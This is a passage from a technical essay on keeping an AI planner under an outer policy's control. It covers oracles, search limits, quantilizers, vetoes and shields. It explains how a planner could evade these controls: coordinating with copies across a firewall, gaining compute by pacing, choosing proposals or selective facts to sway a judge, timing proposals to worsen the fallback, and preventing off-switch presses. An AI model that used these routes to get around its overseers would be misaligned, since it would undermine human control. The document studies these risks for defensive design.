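where $I_E$ is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. $S$ is a scoring rule that pays most, on average, for an honest estimate, such as $-(F-o)^2$. Since only hidden answers earn anything, the best answer is $\mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$, the value to expect if nobody reads the forecast. The oracle gains nothing by influencing its readers.

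They tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Published predictions were partly self-fulfilling, because a company whose prediction was published earned 70% of what it would have earned otherwise plus 60% of the prediction. If a company would otherwise have earned 6 and the network predicted 6, publishing the prediction raised the profit to $4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8$. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones, because it was predicting what companies would earn if nobody saw the prediction.

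The design has practical drawbacks. The network learned only from erased answers, so if the clinic erased one forecast in a hundred, it would need 50,000 forecasts to get 500 training examples. The clinic also couldn't simply ask a second oracle after an erasure, because the first might predict that people would read the second's answer and include that answer's influence in its own forecast. In Holtman's version, erasures happen only in the planning world, so people always get an answer, but the forecast then depends on how well the oracle can model a world in which nobody reads the forecast.

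A counterfactual oracle suits forecasts better than plans. The clinic can check a forecast of glove use by counting the gloves it used, even if nobody read the forecast. But it can't find out whether a hidden purchasing plan would have worked unless something carries the plan out, and the plan's effects would then influence the score again.

### Copies that coordinate without a message

Copies of the same planner may be able to coordinate even if a firewall stops messages between them. *Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates this with a button that gives an agent 1 point in the current episode and takes 10 points from the agent in the next. An agent that values only its own episode may still decline to press it if it realises that its predecessor was a copy of itself, facing the same choice and reasoning in the same way. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, which leaves it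 with $1 - 10 = -9$, whereas if it refrains, its predecessor probably did too, which leaves it with 0. Treating one's own choice as a guide to what similar reasoners choose is called *superrationality*.

The copies needn't be perfect. Let $p$ be the probability that the predecessor made the same choice. Pressing is then worth $1 - 10p$ and refraining is worth $-10(1-p)$, so an agent that reasons this way refrains whenever $p$ is above 0.55. At the clinic, each call might pay €200 more for a supplier that offers later discounts, assuming that earlier calls had done the same for its benefit. The planner would then be working toward a long-term saving, even though no call had a long-term objective and nothing had crossed the firewall.

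Whether this happens depends on how the planner makes decisions. An agent that follows causal decision theory presses the button, because pressing now can't change what its predecessor did. A hand-written search that scores each plan by its predicted effects does the same. The worry is about planners that can reason about themselves. *Open Problems with Myopia* adds that even a causal reasoner would have reason to turn itself into a different kind of agent if it could, since agents that don't press the button do better overall.

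Very simple learners can reach the same result without reasoning about copies. In the prisoner's dilemma test, Krueger and colleagues also tried Q-learning, a method that estimates the average reward for each action, with no outer loop. In three of five runs, it settled into cooperating 80–90% of the time. The learner usually repeated its last choice, so most of its cooperation followed cooperation, which earned 0, and most of its defection followed defection, which earned −0.5. Cooperation therefore looked about as good as defection, although it was worse in any given round. Context swapping worked here too.

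One reader of *Open Problems with Myopia* expects the training method to determine whether agents collude with their copies. Methods that reinforce individual actions should teach agents to defect, provided training includes dilemmas in which they face their copies, while methods that select whole policies could favour collusion. The experiments by Krueger and colleagues mostly fit this prediction, but the Q-learning runs are an exception, since that method did not select among policies.

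A firewall can even make the problem worse. In another version of the example, pressing the button takes 10 points from every agent after the thousandth step. An agent that knows it is at step 5 loses nothing by pressing. An agent that can't tell which step it is at, and thinks there is more than a 10% chance it is past the thousandth, does better not to press. A planner that sees no date, no history and no count of earlier calls is like the second agent, so the clinic would do better to include the date in every query.

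## Does a limit on search strength keep the planner's proposals safe?

A planner that serves only the current query, has no information about people and saves no notes can still search as hard as its hardware allows unless designers limit its search. The main reason to set a limit is that every scoring function makes some errors, so a planner that evaluates more options is more likely to find one that is scored far too highly.

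### Why the winning proposal disappoints

Suppose the clinic's planner gives each proposal a score $S = V + X$, where $V$ is the proposal's true value and $X$ is the scoring error. Suppose also that $V$ and $X$ are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Value and error then contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average half of any score is real:

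$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S] = \tfrac{1}{2}S$$

The planner examines $n$ proposals and returns the one with the highest score.

| Proposals examined | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

The scoring errors average zero across all proposals, but the winners' scores tend to be too high because an error that raises a proposal's score helps it win. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid typically overestimates what the item is worth.

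More search still helps the clinic, because the true value rises in every row. An outer policy that knows about the effect can halve each score before relying on it, so a cap on $n$ would only cost money. A more accurate score would help more than a cap. If the errors had a standard deviation of 3, only a tenth of each score would reflect true value. The best of 100 proposals would then score 7.9 but be worth 0.8, less than the best of ten under the original score.

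### When large errors are too common

Halving the score works because large errors are extremely rare under a bell curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error above $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

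Suppose a proposal scores 10. If value and error both follow the bell curve, a value of 5 with an error of 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as a value of 0 with an error of 10. Now suppose value still follows the bell curve, but the probability density of large errors falls only as $1/x^3$. Then a value of 0 with an error of 10 is about 34,000 times as likely as a value of 5 with an error of 5. In this case, a very high score suggests a large error, such as a supplier's listing that gives the price of one box as the price of a pallet.

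Kwa and colleagues prove a general version. If the error is independent of the value and its tail is sufficiently heavier, then

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V \mid X+V \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V]$$

Proposals with extreme scores are then worth no more, on average, than proposals picked at random. If the error's tail is light enough and the value has no upper limit, their average value instead grows without bound as scores rise.

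The researchers also examined the tails of the score distributions of two reward models, which are networks that score text for use in training or selection. Most of the samples looked roughly normal, and a deliberate search for high-scoring text found only modest scores. These results suggest light-tailed errors, but the researchers warn that later reward models may differ and that real errors are probably not independent of value. Price lists with misplaced decimal points seem more likely to produce heavy tails than these reward models' scores.

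### Where more search starts to hurt

Several recent papers study *best-of-n* sampling, a simple form of search in which a language model writes $n$ answers and a scoring model picks the highest. In Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, each answer is either correct or incorrect, and the scores of each kind follow their own bell curve. With few samples, the kind with the higher average score tends to win. With many samples, the kind with the wider spread wins, because it produces the most extreme scores. So if correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, accuracy first rises with $n$ and then falls toward zero. The incorrect answers catch up at roughly

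$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ are the average scores of correct and incorrect answers, and $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$ are their standard deviations. Suppose the standard deviations differ by 0.5. If the averages differ by 1, the crossover comes at about 7 samples. If they differ by 1.5, it comes at 90, and if they differ by 2, at about 3,000. A designer who slightly misjudges the scorer could therefore set the budget far too high.

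Yano and colleagues propose an automatic way to stop early. It fits two bell curves to the scores without knowing which answers are correct, and assumes that the curve with the higher average belongs to the correct ones. The method would fail for a planner whose bad proposals usually score higher than its good ones.

The scorer can matter more than the amount of search. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, consider one good candidate among $n-1$ bad ones, all scored with the same noise $\sigma$. The luckiest bad candidate gains about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(n-1)}$ from the noise, while the good one gains nothing on average. If the good candidate's true advantage is $\Delta$, search should help up to about

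$$\hat n = 1+\exp\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

candidates. When $\Delta=\sigma$ this is fewer than three, and when $\Delta=3\sigma$ it is about 91. The assumption that only one candidate is good makes the estimate cautious.

One study tested three language models on 5,975 reasoning questions using beam search. At each step, this method extends each of $k$ partial solutions in $k$ ways and keeps the $k$ highest-scoring results. The study used two scorers, the model's own confidence in its text and a network trained to judge reasoning steps.

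| Model | Change in accuracy, own confidence | Change in accuracy, trained scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | About 0 points | +3.4 points |
| Llama | −5.4 points | +6.2 points |
| Mistral | −3.9 points | +8.9 points |

The figures compare $k=4$ with no search. The same number of candidates helped with one scorer and had no effect or caused harm with the other, so a fixed number cannot serve as a general safety standard. The researchers could not test more than 16 candidates per step because of the cost of the runs, so the experiment doesn't show how far the trained scorer can be trusted.

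A designer could instead measure true value on a sample of past proposals and choose the $n$ that maximizes it. Khalaf and colleagues offer an algorithm for this, HedgeTune, which relies on a theorem that true reward under best-of-n changes direction at most once as $n$ grows. They tested it on 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. Where more samples first raised and then lowered the true reward, tuning $n$ reduced the decline.

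They state the theorem for any bounded reward, but it seems to need a further condition, that true value changes direction at most once as the score rises. Suppose the clinic's scores are exactly right except that 1% of proposals contain a misread price that adds 20 points. With true values from the same bell curve as before, the highest-scoring of 10 proposals is worth 1.4 on average. The highest-scoring of 100 is worth 1.1, because the planner has probably picked one with a misread price. The highest-scoring of 1,000 is worth 1.5, because about ten proposals have a misread price and the planner picks the best of them. Measurements at small budgets would not have predicted this fall and rise.

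Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show why no single budget suits every query. For rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that best-of-n falls short of a good comparison policy by at most an amount of the order of

$$\frac{C\,\log(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of samples, $C$ is larger when the base model rarely produces what the comparison policy would, and $\varepsilon$ is the scorer's typical error. The first term falls with more samples because a good answer is more likely to be among them. The second grows because the scorer's worst mistakes are more likely to be among them too. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the second term is 0.1 at 100 samples and reaches 1, the whole range of the reward, at 10,000. They also construct cases in which performance really does decline at about this rate. As they point out, it may be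 impossible to know the critical number in advance for a particular prompt. A budget that suits glove orders might be too large for a query about an unfamiliar drug.

The problem remains when a pass-or-fail check replaces the score. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that an incomplete checker can let through false positives as the number of samples grows.

### Stopping early

The planner could also *satisfice*, which means stopping at the first adequate option, such as the first order that saves €200. This works well if the planner tries ordinary orders in random sequence, because the first adequate one will probably be ordinary too. But the rule also lets a planner try its most extreme idea first. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) objects that a satisficer might build a maximiser, since maximising is a very effective way to reach a threshold.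 When errors are heavy-tailed, a demanding threshold also mostly selects mistakes, because the limit that Kwa and colleagues prove applies to a planner that picks at random among options above a threshold.

A depth limit restricts how many steps ahead the planner looks. One commentator recommends doing as much planning as possible in an explicit tree search, where people can inspect the predicted states and reduce the depth. The commentator argues that an agent unable to plan beyond a dozen steps couldn't carry out a long deception. This argument fails if the planner evaluates the last step with a learned estimate of later reward, like MuZero's, because that estimate can reflect outcomes beyond the depth limit. It also fails if a single step can install a program. Sometimes a shallower search doesn't hurt performance. Dalal and colleagues cite earlier work in which deeper tree search with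 a learned value estimate made a policy worse.

A time limit is easy to enforce, but how much search it allows depends on the computer's speed. If the clinic allows ten seconds per call and then buys a computer ten times as fast, the planner examines ten times as many options even though nobody has changed the setting.

Best-of-n offers a more exact limit because it starts from a *base distribution*, the proposals the system would make without any selection. Let $u$ be the fraction of the base distribution that scores below a given option. Without selection, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Best-of-n changes its density to $n u^{n-1}$, which favours values near 1. Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, and here it equals

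$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\bigl(n u^{n-1}\bigr)\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This is 1.4 for $n=10$, 3.6 for $n=100$ and 5.9 for $n=1{,}000$. If different options can tie, the formula becomes an upper bound.

These numbers grow slowly, but a small divergence isn't always reassuring. Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores are heavy-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high average scores and almost no divergence from the base. Suppose one option in $10^{12}$ mistakenly scores above a million, and a policy makes such options ten million times as common, raising their frequency to one in 100,000. This adds at least 10 to the average score, yet the divergence is below 0.0002.

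Best-of-n makes no option more than $n$ times as likely as before, because its density $n u^{n-1}$ never exceeds $n$. When $n$ is small, this cap protects better than a small divergence does.

### Choosing at random among the best

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* builds on the same cap. As MIRI describes it, a quantilizer ranks the options in a base distribution by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$. The base distribution might be the actions a person would be likely to take. If $D(a)$ is the probability of action $a$ under the base distribution, the quantilizer chooses it with probability at most $D(a)/q$. For any cost $c(a)$ that is never negative,

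$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}[c]$$

The bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. Suppose one ordinary clinic order in a million leads to a disaster that the score doesn't reflect. With $q=0.01$, the probability of disaster is at most one in ten thousand per call. The bound rises to 1% over 100 calls and to 100% over 10,000 calls, where it no longer limits the risk. If every call carried the maximum risk independently, the chance of at least one disaster in 10,000 calls would be 63%. A clinic that calls its planner once a day would take 27 years to make that many calls, but a system that calls it once a minute would take a week.

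Best-of-100 has the same cap, since both methods make an option at most 100 times as likely. On average, the quantilizer's choice beats 99.5% of the base distribution, compared with 99.0% for best-of-100. The quantilizer can also search more widely without selecting more aggressively, for example by examining 100,000 proposals and choosing at random among the top 1,000. A satisficer that draws from the base distribution until an option passes its threshold is also a quantilizer, with $q$ equal to the fraction of options that pass.

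The choice of $q$ depends on what the score might leave out. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, calls a set of demonstrations adequate if their average hidden cost is at most some number $k$. If the demonstrations are adequate and there are no hidden benefits, a quantilizer's average true value is at least its average score minus $k/q$.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that predicted savings on ordinary orders average zero with a standard deviation of €100, and that hidden costs average €2 an order.

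| Fraction kept, $q$ | Average predicted saving | Largest possible average hidden cost | Guaranteed average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | €0 | €2 | −€2 |
| 0.1 | €176 | €20 | €156 |
| 0.01 | €267 | €200 | €67 |
| 0.001 | €337 | €2,000 | −€1,663 |

The worst case assumes that all the hidden cost falls on the orders with the best scores. This sometimes happens, as when orders are cheapest because they skip a safety check. A moderate $q$ gives up some of the saving but protects against this, which halving the predicted saving would not do.

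Carey shows that the quantilizer loses its guarantee if hidden benefits and hidden costs can both be unlimited. Ordinary orders might look harmless on average only because rare disasters and rare windfalls cancel out, and the quantilizer could keep the disasters while dropping the windfalls. In that case, only imitation has a guarantee. If hidden losses are limited but hidden benefits aren't, either full optimisation or imitation gives the best guarantee.

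Carey also compared quantilizers with imitation and ordinary reinforcement learning on three games with flawed scores. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the flaw in all three. It kept a car on a hill because the score rewarded moving right, made a hopping robot fall forward because the score rewarded leaning, and trapped a pinball between two bumpers. Quantilizers did better than ordinary reinforcement learning in every game, but they clearly beat imitation only in the hopping game, and only with $q=0.01$. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The guarantee applied only to pinball, where the quantilizers had 380 recorded games to learn from. The top 1% of 380 is fewer than four games, so a strict quantilizer needs a very large set of examples.

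One critic considers quantilizers a failure because a perfect optimiser limited to a message of about $\log_2(1/q)$ bits would do about as well, and researchers had already found limits on an AI's output unsatisfactory. For $q=0.01$ the message is under seven bits, and the clinic's order form allows eight. A reader replied that a quantilizer is only as safe or as clever as its base distribution. The reply is persuasive because seven bits can pick one item from a list of 128, which is harmless if the items are ordinary glove orders but could be very dangerous if they are programs.

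The base distribution also affects whether a quantilizer delegates its task to a maximiser. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer can avoid building a maximiser if doing so is very unlikely under its base distribution. If one ordinary proposal in 10,000 would install a program that buys gloves all year, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ proposes one at most 1% of the time. If staff often install such programs, the bound gives little protection.

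More recent selection methods also avoid always taking the highest-scoring answer. Huang and colleagues describe an algorithm that accepts an answer with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds a cutoff. A separate setting limits how much more likely any answer can become, which guarantees a minimum level of performance however many samples the system draws. On grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy under best-of-n rose and then fell with more samples, while accuracy under their method did not decline. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes that approach as too conservative because it can reject good answers that are only slightly unusual. Its method trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, then lowers the scores of answers that look unfamiliar. Accuracy on the same kind of problem kept improving with more samples.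 These results come from tasks where people can check the answer, and they don't show how either method would handle proposals that mislead the person checking them.

### How a limit leaks

Training can make up for a limit on how much the planner searches during each call. In 2021, Andy Jones found in board game experiments that increasing training computation about tenfold could replace about a fifteenfold increase at test time. Ruoss and colleagues showed in 2024 that a trained network could play strong chess without any search, and MuZero played Atari games well with a single simulation. Someone who inspected only the budget for each call would wrongly conclude that such systems are weak.

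The same thing can happen with best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues cite several methods that train a model to produce directly the answers that best-of-n would have selected. Suppose engineers train the clinic's planner until it reproduces the results of best-of-10 exactly. The fraction of its proposals that rank below $u$ in the original distribution is then $u^{10}$. If the planner now runs best-of-10 again, the fraction becomes

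$$\left(u^{10}\right)^{10} = u^{100}$$

A limit on search strength weakens when the planner draws proposals from its own earlier choices. If a planner picks the best of ten proposals, and each of those was itself the best of ten, the result equals best-of-100 on the original distribution, although the planner still examines only ten proposals per call. After six rounds of selection, it would equal best-of-a-million. Similarly, a quantilizer that samples from the top 1% of its base distribution ($q=0.01$) has an effective $q$ of $0.0001$ if its own earlier choices become the new base. If one in a million of the original proposals is disastrous, the bound on disasters rises from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred per call. Designers can prevent this by keeping the base distribution fixed. For a planner that places orders, they could take it from orders that staff placed before the planner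 existed.

A planner may also gain computing time through its actions. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found that a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban gives itself extra computing steps in complex situations by pacing back and forth. Each move comes with a fixed amount of computation, so a wasted move gives the network more time to work out a solution. Pacing helped it solve puzzles, so it didn't need a goal of evading a limit to behave this way. The clinic's planner could gain time similarly if an incomplete proposal always led to another call. A limit on computing time for the whole task, including retries, would remove that advantage.

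Repeated calls can increase search strength even if the planner does nothing unusual. If the outer policy makes ten calls that each examine 100 options and keeps the best proposal, it has searched 1,000 options. If it calls again after every refusal, it is also searching for proposals that pass its own veto.

The problem is worse when one call's choice leads to the next. Suppose a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ selects each step of a ten-step purchasing plan separately. Each selection can make its step 100 times as likely, so the complete plan can become up to

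$$100^{10}=10^{20}$$

times as likely as it would be if staff chose every step. A plan that staff would essentially never produce could become routine. This helps explain Taylor's finding, which MIRI reports, that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The planner could instead rank complete ten-step plans and select once from the top 1%, which restores the factor of 100. But this requires a base distribution over complete plans, and the clinic may have only a few examples of year-long purchasing plans.

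Finally, a proposal can call for more search. The program that checks the shelves every hour runs a new search each time. A proposal to hire a broker who will "find the lowest price anywhere" looks ordinary, and the planner may have considered only three options before making it, but the broker will then run a search too. The outer policy has to count that search as part of the plan it is accepting. Otherwise the budget covers only the planner's search for a broker.

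## Is a veto enough for the outer policy to stay in charge?

The outer policy can refuse the broker, like any other proposal. If the policy judges proposals correctly, a veto guarantees that no accepted proposal is worse than the default. This guarantee may be weak, because the planner still chooses which proposal the outer policy sees.

### What the planner gains by choosing the proposal

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies this arrangement in local government. An official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget, and voters either accept it or fall back on a spending level fixed by law. The official wants the largest budget that will pass.

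To apply their model to a planner, we can place the possible outcomes on a line, with the outer policy's ideal at 0, the default at −1, and the planner's ideal at 2. The outer policy ranks outcomes only by their distance from 0, so it accepts anything between −1 and 1. The planner proposes 1, which is as far from 0 as the default. The outer policy accepts because Romer and Rosenthal assume that the proposal wins ties. The outcome has moved two units toward the planner's ideal, but the outer policy has gained nothing from having a planner.

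This system fails the test of subordination. If the planner's ideal were 0.5, it would propose 0.5 and the outer policy would accept that too. For any ideal between −1 and 1, the planner's objective determines what the system does, even though the outer policy's standards haven't changed and its veto works perfectly.

A better default reduces the planner's power. If the default were −0.2, the planner could get no more than 0.2. Romer and Rosenthal prove that when the fall-back budget is already below what the median voter wants, lowering it further never lowers the budget that passes and may raise it. They point out that voters may, paradoxically, be better off if the official can levy some tax without asking them, because refusing the proposal then leaves them with a modest school budget instead of none.

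The clinic's outer policy is in a weak position if refusing an order means running out of gloves. A standing order with the usual supplier, at a slightly high price, would let it refuse any worse proposal. Romer and Rosenthal also assume that the official can't influence the fallback. A planner that chooses when to return its proposal can influence the fallback, because the clinic has fewer gloves each day. A fixed deadline for each call removes that influence.

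The planner can aim for exactly 1 only if it knows what the outer policy will accept. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) studies a proposer who is unsure of the veto player's ideal. If ideals close to the default are more likely than ideals close to the proposer's own, the proposer does best to offer every option between the two and let the veto player choose. This removes most of the proposer's advantage, which is another reason to keep the outer policy's standards out of the planner's world model. But if ideals close to the proposer's own are more likely, the proposer may do best to offer only its own ideal.

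If the outer policy can call the planner again, it may also gain by refusing proposals that are better than the default. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2022) notes that a veto player has this incentive when refusals lead to better offers.

### Holding out for a better proposal

*Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) calculates how much value a judge can get by refusing candidates that fall below a threshold. An agent draws $n$ candidates at random and submits one. Each candidate has a value $x$ to the judge and a value $y$ to the agent, and the two may be unrelated. The judge sees the submitted candidate's $x$ and accepts if it reaches a threshold $\theta$ announced beforehand. If the judge refuses, both get 0.

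With a suitable threshold, the judge's average result is at least half of what the judge would get by searching the same $n$ candidates in person. One such threshold is the median value of the best candidate. Half the time, at least one candidate then passes, and the agent submits a passing one because a refusal earns it nothing. This secures at least $\theta$ half the time. Now consider any one candidate that passes. With probability at least one half, none of the others does, so the agent has to submit this one and the judge also receives whatever it is worth beyond $\theta$. Together, these give

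$$\mathbb{E}[x_{\text{accepted}}] \ \ge\ \tfrac12\,\theta + \tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\left[\max(x_i-\theta,\,0)\right] \ \ge\ \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[x_{\text{best}}]$$

One half is the worst case over all distributions, and many distributions give better results. If savings on glove orders are equally likely to be anywhere from €0 to €100, the best of ten orders saves €91 on average. With a threshold of €79, at least one order passes 91% of the time, so the clinic saves at least €71 on average, whatever the planner's objective. The guarantee also rises from 50% to about 63% if the values to the two sides are independent. If the judge can also see $y$ and demands more from proposals that the agent especially likes, the guarantee approaches 75% as the number of candidates grows.

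Kleinberg and Kleinberg show that, in this model, a judge with the right set of acceptable answers can achieve with a single proposal anything the judge could achieve through menus, explanations or several rounds of messages.

The guarantee requires the judge to see $x$ exactly, keep to the threshold, and know both the number of candidates and the distribution they come from. The candidates must also be independent draws, and none can be worse than the default.

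If the planner can influence the judge, we can no longer assume that the judge sees $x$ exactly. For example, if a flattering description adds €30 to an order's apparent saving, a threshold of €79 admits orders that save only €49. If some orders can also do harm, the guarantee no longer holds, because a misjudged order may be worse than buying nothing.

The outer policy may also fail to keep to its threshold. On Thursday evening, with the shelf nearly empty, accepting an order that saves €60 looks better than refusing it, even if the threshold is higher. A planner that predicts the outer policy will accept such an order has no reason to meet the threshold. Enforcing the threshold in ordinary code prevents these exceptions, but the code can't correct a saving that the planner has overstated.

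### Persuading or confusing the judge

The planner can sway the outer policy using only true information. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) models a proposer and a judge who are both uncertain of the judge's ideal, but the proposer can commission a study and choose which question it answers. Suppose the default is 0, the proposer's ideal is 1, and the judge's ideal is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1. The judge accepts a positive proposal only if it is at most twice the judge's expected ideal. Without further information, the expected ideal is 0, so the judge refuses every positive proposal.

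The proposer then commissions a study that reports only whether the judge's ideal is above 0. Half the time it is, and in those cases the judge's expected ideal becomes 0.5 and the judge accepts a proposal of 1. The proposer now gets its own ideal half the time instead of never. The judge gains nothing on average, because a proposal at twice the expected ideal is no better than the default. A study that revealed the ideal more precisely would have let the judge refuse in many of these cases. The clinic's planner could do something similar by reporting that a supplier meets the safety standard without saying by how much. The outer policy can prevent this by fixing in advance which facts every proposal must include.

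Some proposals are too complicated for the outer policy to assess. In *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026) consider a proposer who privately sees several workable options and submits one. In their example, each option is worth $x$ to the proposer and $2-x$ to the judge, where $x$ follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1. About 86% of options benefit both sides, but a judge who can never assess a proposal should accept it only if the proposer had at most three options. This is because the proposer submits the option with the largest $x$, which averages 1.83 among three options and leaves the judge an average gain of 0.17, but averages 2.08 among four and leaves a loss.

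Ali and colleagues then give the proposer eight options and let the judge assess the proposal a quarter of the time, without the proposer knowing when. In equilibrium, about 84% of proposals benefit both sides, but the judge accepts only 34%. A judge who can't assess the proposal accepts just 17% of the time, because accepting more often would make it worthwhile for the proposer to submit worse ones. Picking one of the eight options at random would raise the judge's average gain from 0.1 to 1.03, and even the proposer's from 0.58 to 0.90.

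A large search budget can therefore make a planner both less useful and more dangerous, because the outer policy has to trust its proposals less. Asking for two options instead of one helps only if the planner had few to choose from. With eight or more, it lowers acceptance to about a quarter in the example, although the outer policy still does slightly better than with one. These results assume that the outer policy considers why the planner chose an option. If it took proposals at face value, it would accept everything that looks good on average, and the planner could exploit that.

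### Three places for a rule

A veto applies the rules of conduct after the search. Designers can instead apply them to the options the planner considers, or build them into the score it uses to rank plans.

The philosopher Michael Bratman described human intentions as limits on options. When someone has decided to spend Friday at a conference, that decision normally keeps them from considering a lunch across town, so they don't have to weigh it up and reject it. This saves effort and makes their behavior easier to predict. In the same way, the outer policy at the clinic could decide that each product gets one order a week, and the planner would then never compare split orders.

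The same imperfect check can give very different results depending on where it is applied. Suppose that 100 rule-breaking orders would each save more than any permitted order, and that the check has an independent 1% chance of wrongly passing each of them. It passes every permitted order.

| Where the check applies | Chance that a rule-breaking order goes through | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| To one finished proposal | 1% | Default |
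| To up to ten proposals, best first | 10% | Default |
| To proposals without limit, best first | 63% | Permitted order |
| To every option before the search | 63% | Permitted order |
| To every option, with a second, independent check on the proposal | 0.6% | Usually the default, sometimes a permitted order |

A planner that ignores the check returns the order it ranks highest, which passes by chance one time in a hundred. A planner that searches everything the check allows will find the check's mistakes, because the orders it wrongly allows are the ones that save the most. Unlimited retries have the same effect. A single veto is the safest of the simple arrangements, but here it gives the clinic the default 99% of the time, so the planner is of little use.

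The figures for a single veto and for ten proposals also hold only if the planner can't predict the check's result. If it could predict which rule-breaking orders would pass, it would propose one whenever one existed, and the chance would again be 63%.

A rule in the score behaves like a limit on options if the penalty for breaking it exceeds any possible saving. If the penalty is smaller, the planner may choose an order even when the check has correctly recognised that it breaks the rule.

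### Scoring plans for human control

In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes proposes putting the rule in the score. His planner combines two scores, each measuring how well a plan matches a learned concept. The concepts are "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips in the universe" and "the humans will remain in control".

How the planner combines the scores determines whether it can trade human control for paperclips. Byrnes suggests a weighted average as one option. With equal weights, a plan that scores 60 for paperclips and 90 for human control averages 75, so it loses to a plan that scores 100 and 55, which averages 77.5. Requiring a minimum control score above 55 would rule out the second plan.

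An AI with an external filter might plan to remove the filter. Putting the rule in the score helps prevent this, because Byrnes's AI would assess its plans against the concept of human control. A plan to rewrite itself, or to build a successor that ignores people, would score badly. Byrnes acknowledges that the AI might still do such things by accident.

The main objection is that the planner's search will select plans that the system wrongly recognises as keeping humans in control, just as it selects plans that benefit from other scoring errors. For example, a plan might send the clinic's manager a daily list of 300 orders, with a button to cancel each one. The plan may closely match "the humans will remain in control" because the manager receives every order and can cancel any of them, but nobody could read the list in time.

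Byrnes suggests that when a concept breaks down in an unfamiliar situation, the AI could notice that the associations that make up the concept no longer occur together. In the example, the manager can cancel any order but doesn't know what the clinic is buying, although someone with that power usually would. The AI could then lower the plan's score or ask a person. He also suggests combining several concepts, such as "I'm being helpful" and "I'm behaving in a way that my programmers intended". He calls the problem important, hard and unsolved, but knows of no argument that it dooms the whole approach.

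The warning sign in this reply is useful, but a detector for broken concepts is another learned recogniser, and the planner's search will also favour plans that this detector misses. Several recognisers would help a lot if their mistakes were independent. In the earlier calculation, two independent checks on every option would reduce the 63% to about 1%. Recognisers that learned from the same text would probably share many of their mistakes, which would make the benefit much smaller.

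Scoring whole courses of events can also reward a planner for preventing refusals. In the discussion of the essay, one participant proposed a ranking of outcomes for an off-switch: best if the person doesn't press it, next best if the person presses it and the AI turns off, and worst if the person presses it and nothing happens. Another participant pointed out that this ranking gives the AI a reason to keep the person from pressing the switch. Similarly, a plan that keeps the manager from wanting to refuse an order would score better than one that respects a refusal. An outer policy can avoid this problem if the planner's score doesn't depend on whether anyone refuses.

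### Shields

Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shielding in 2018 as a veto for systems that learn from rewards. Engineers write a safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen over time, and supply a simplified model of the environment. An algorithm works out in advance which situations allow the system to keep following the rule, whatever happens next. The shield blocks any action that could take the system outside those situations and substitutes a safe one.

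A shield can act long before anything breaks the rule. Suppose a clinic must never have fewer than 50 boxes of gloves, uses up to 20 a day, and waits two days for deliveries. Staff may use 40 boxes before an order arrives, so the clinic has to order while it still has at least 90. The shield must block the choice to order nothing as soon as stock falls below 110, because the next day it could be below 90.

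In simulated tasks that included driving a car and controlling a water tank, the shields kept learners within their rules during training, when they would otherwise have tried unsafe actions. Later designs relax the method's requirements. Jansen and colleagues (2020) used shields that block actions too likely to break the rule, for environments where no action is completely safe. Könighofer and colleagues (2023) did the calculation while the system was running instead of beforehand, so it only had to cover situations that might soon arise.

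A shield doesn't depend on the planner's objective, how hard it searches, or how persuasively it words its plans. But it guarantees only the rule engineers wrote, in the environment they modelled. A shield that enforces a limit on each order would still approve the split order. A weekly limit would catch it, but engineers would struggle to express "don't mislead the manager" in terms of stock levels and prices.

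### Separating moral reasons from effectiveness

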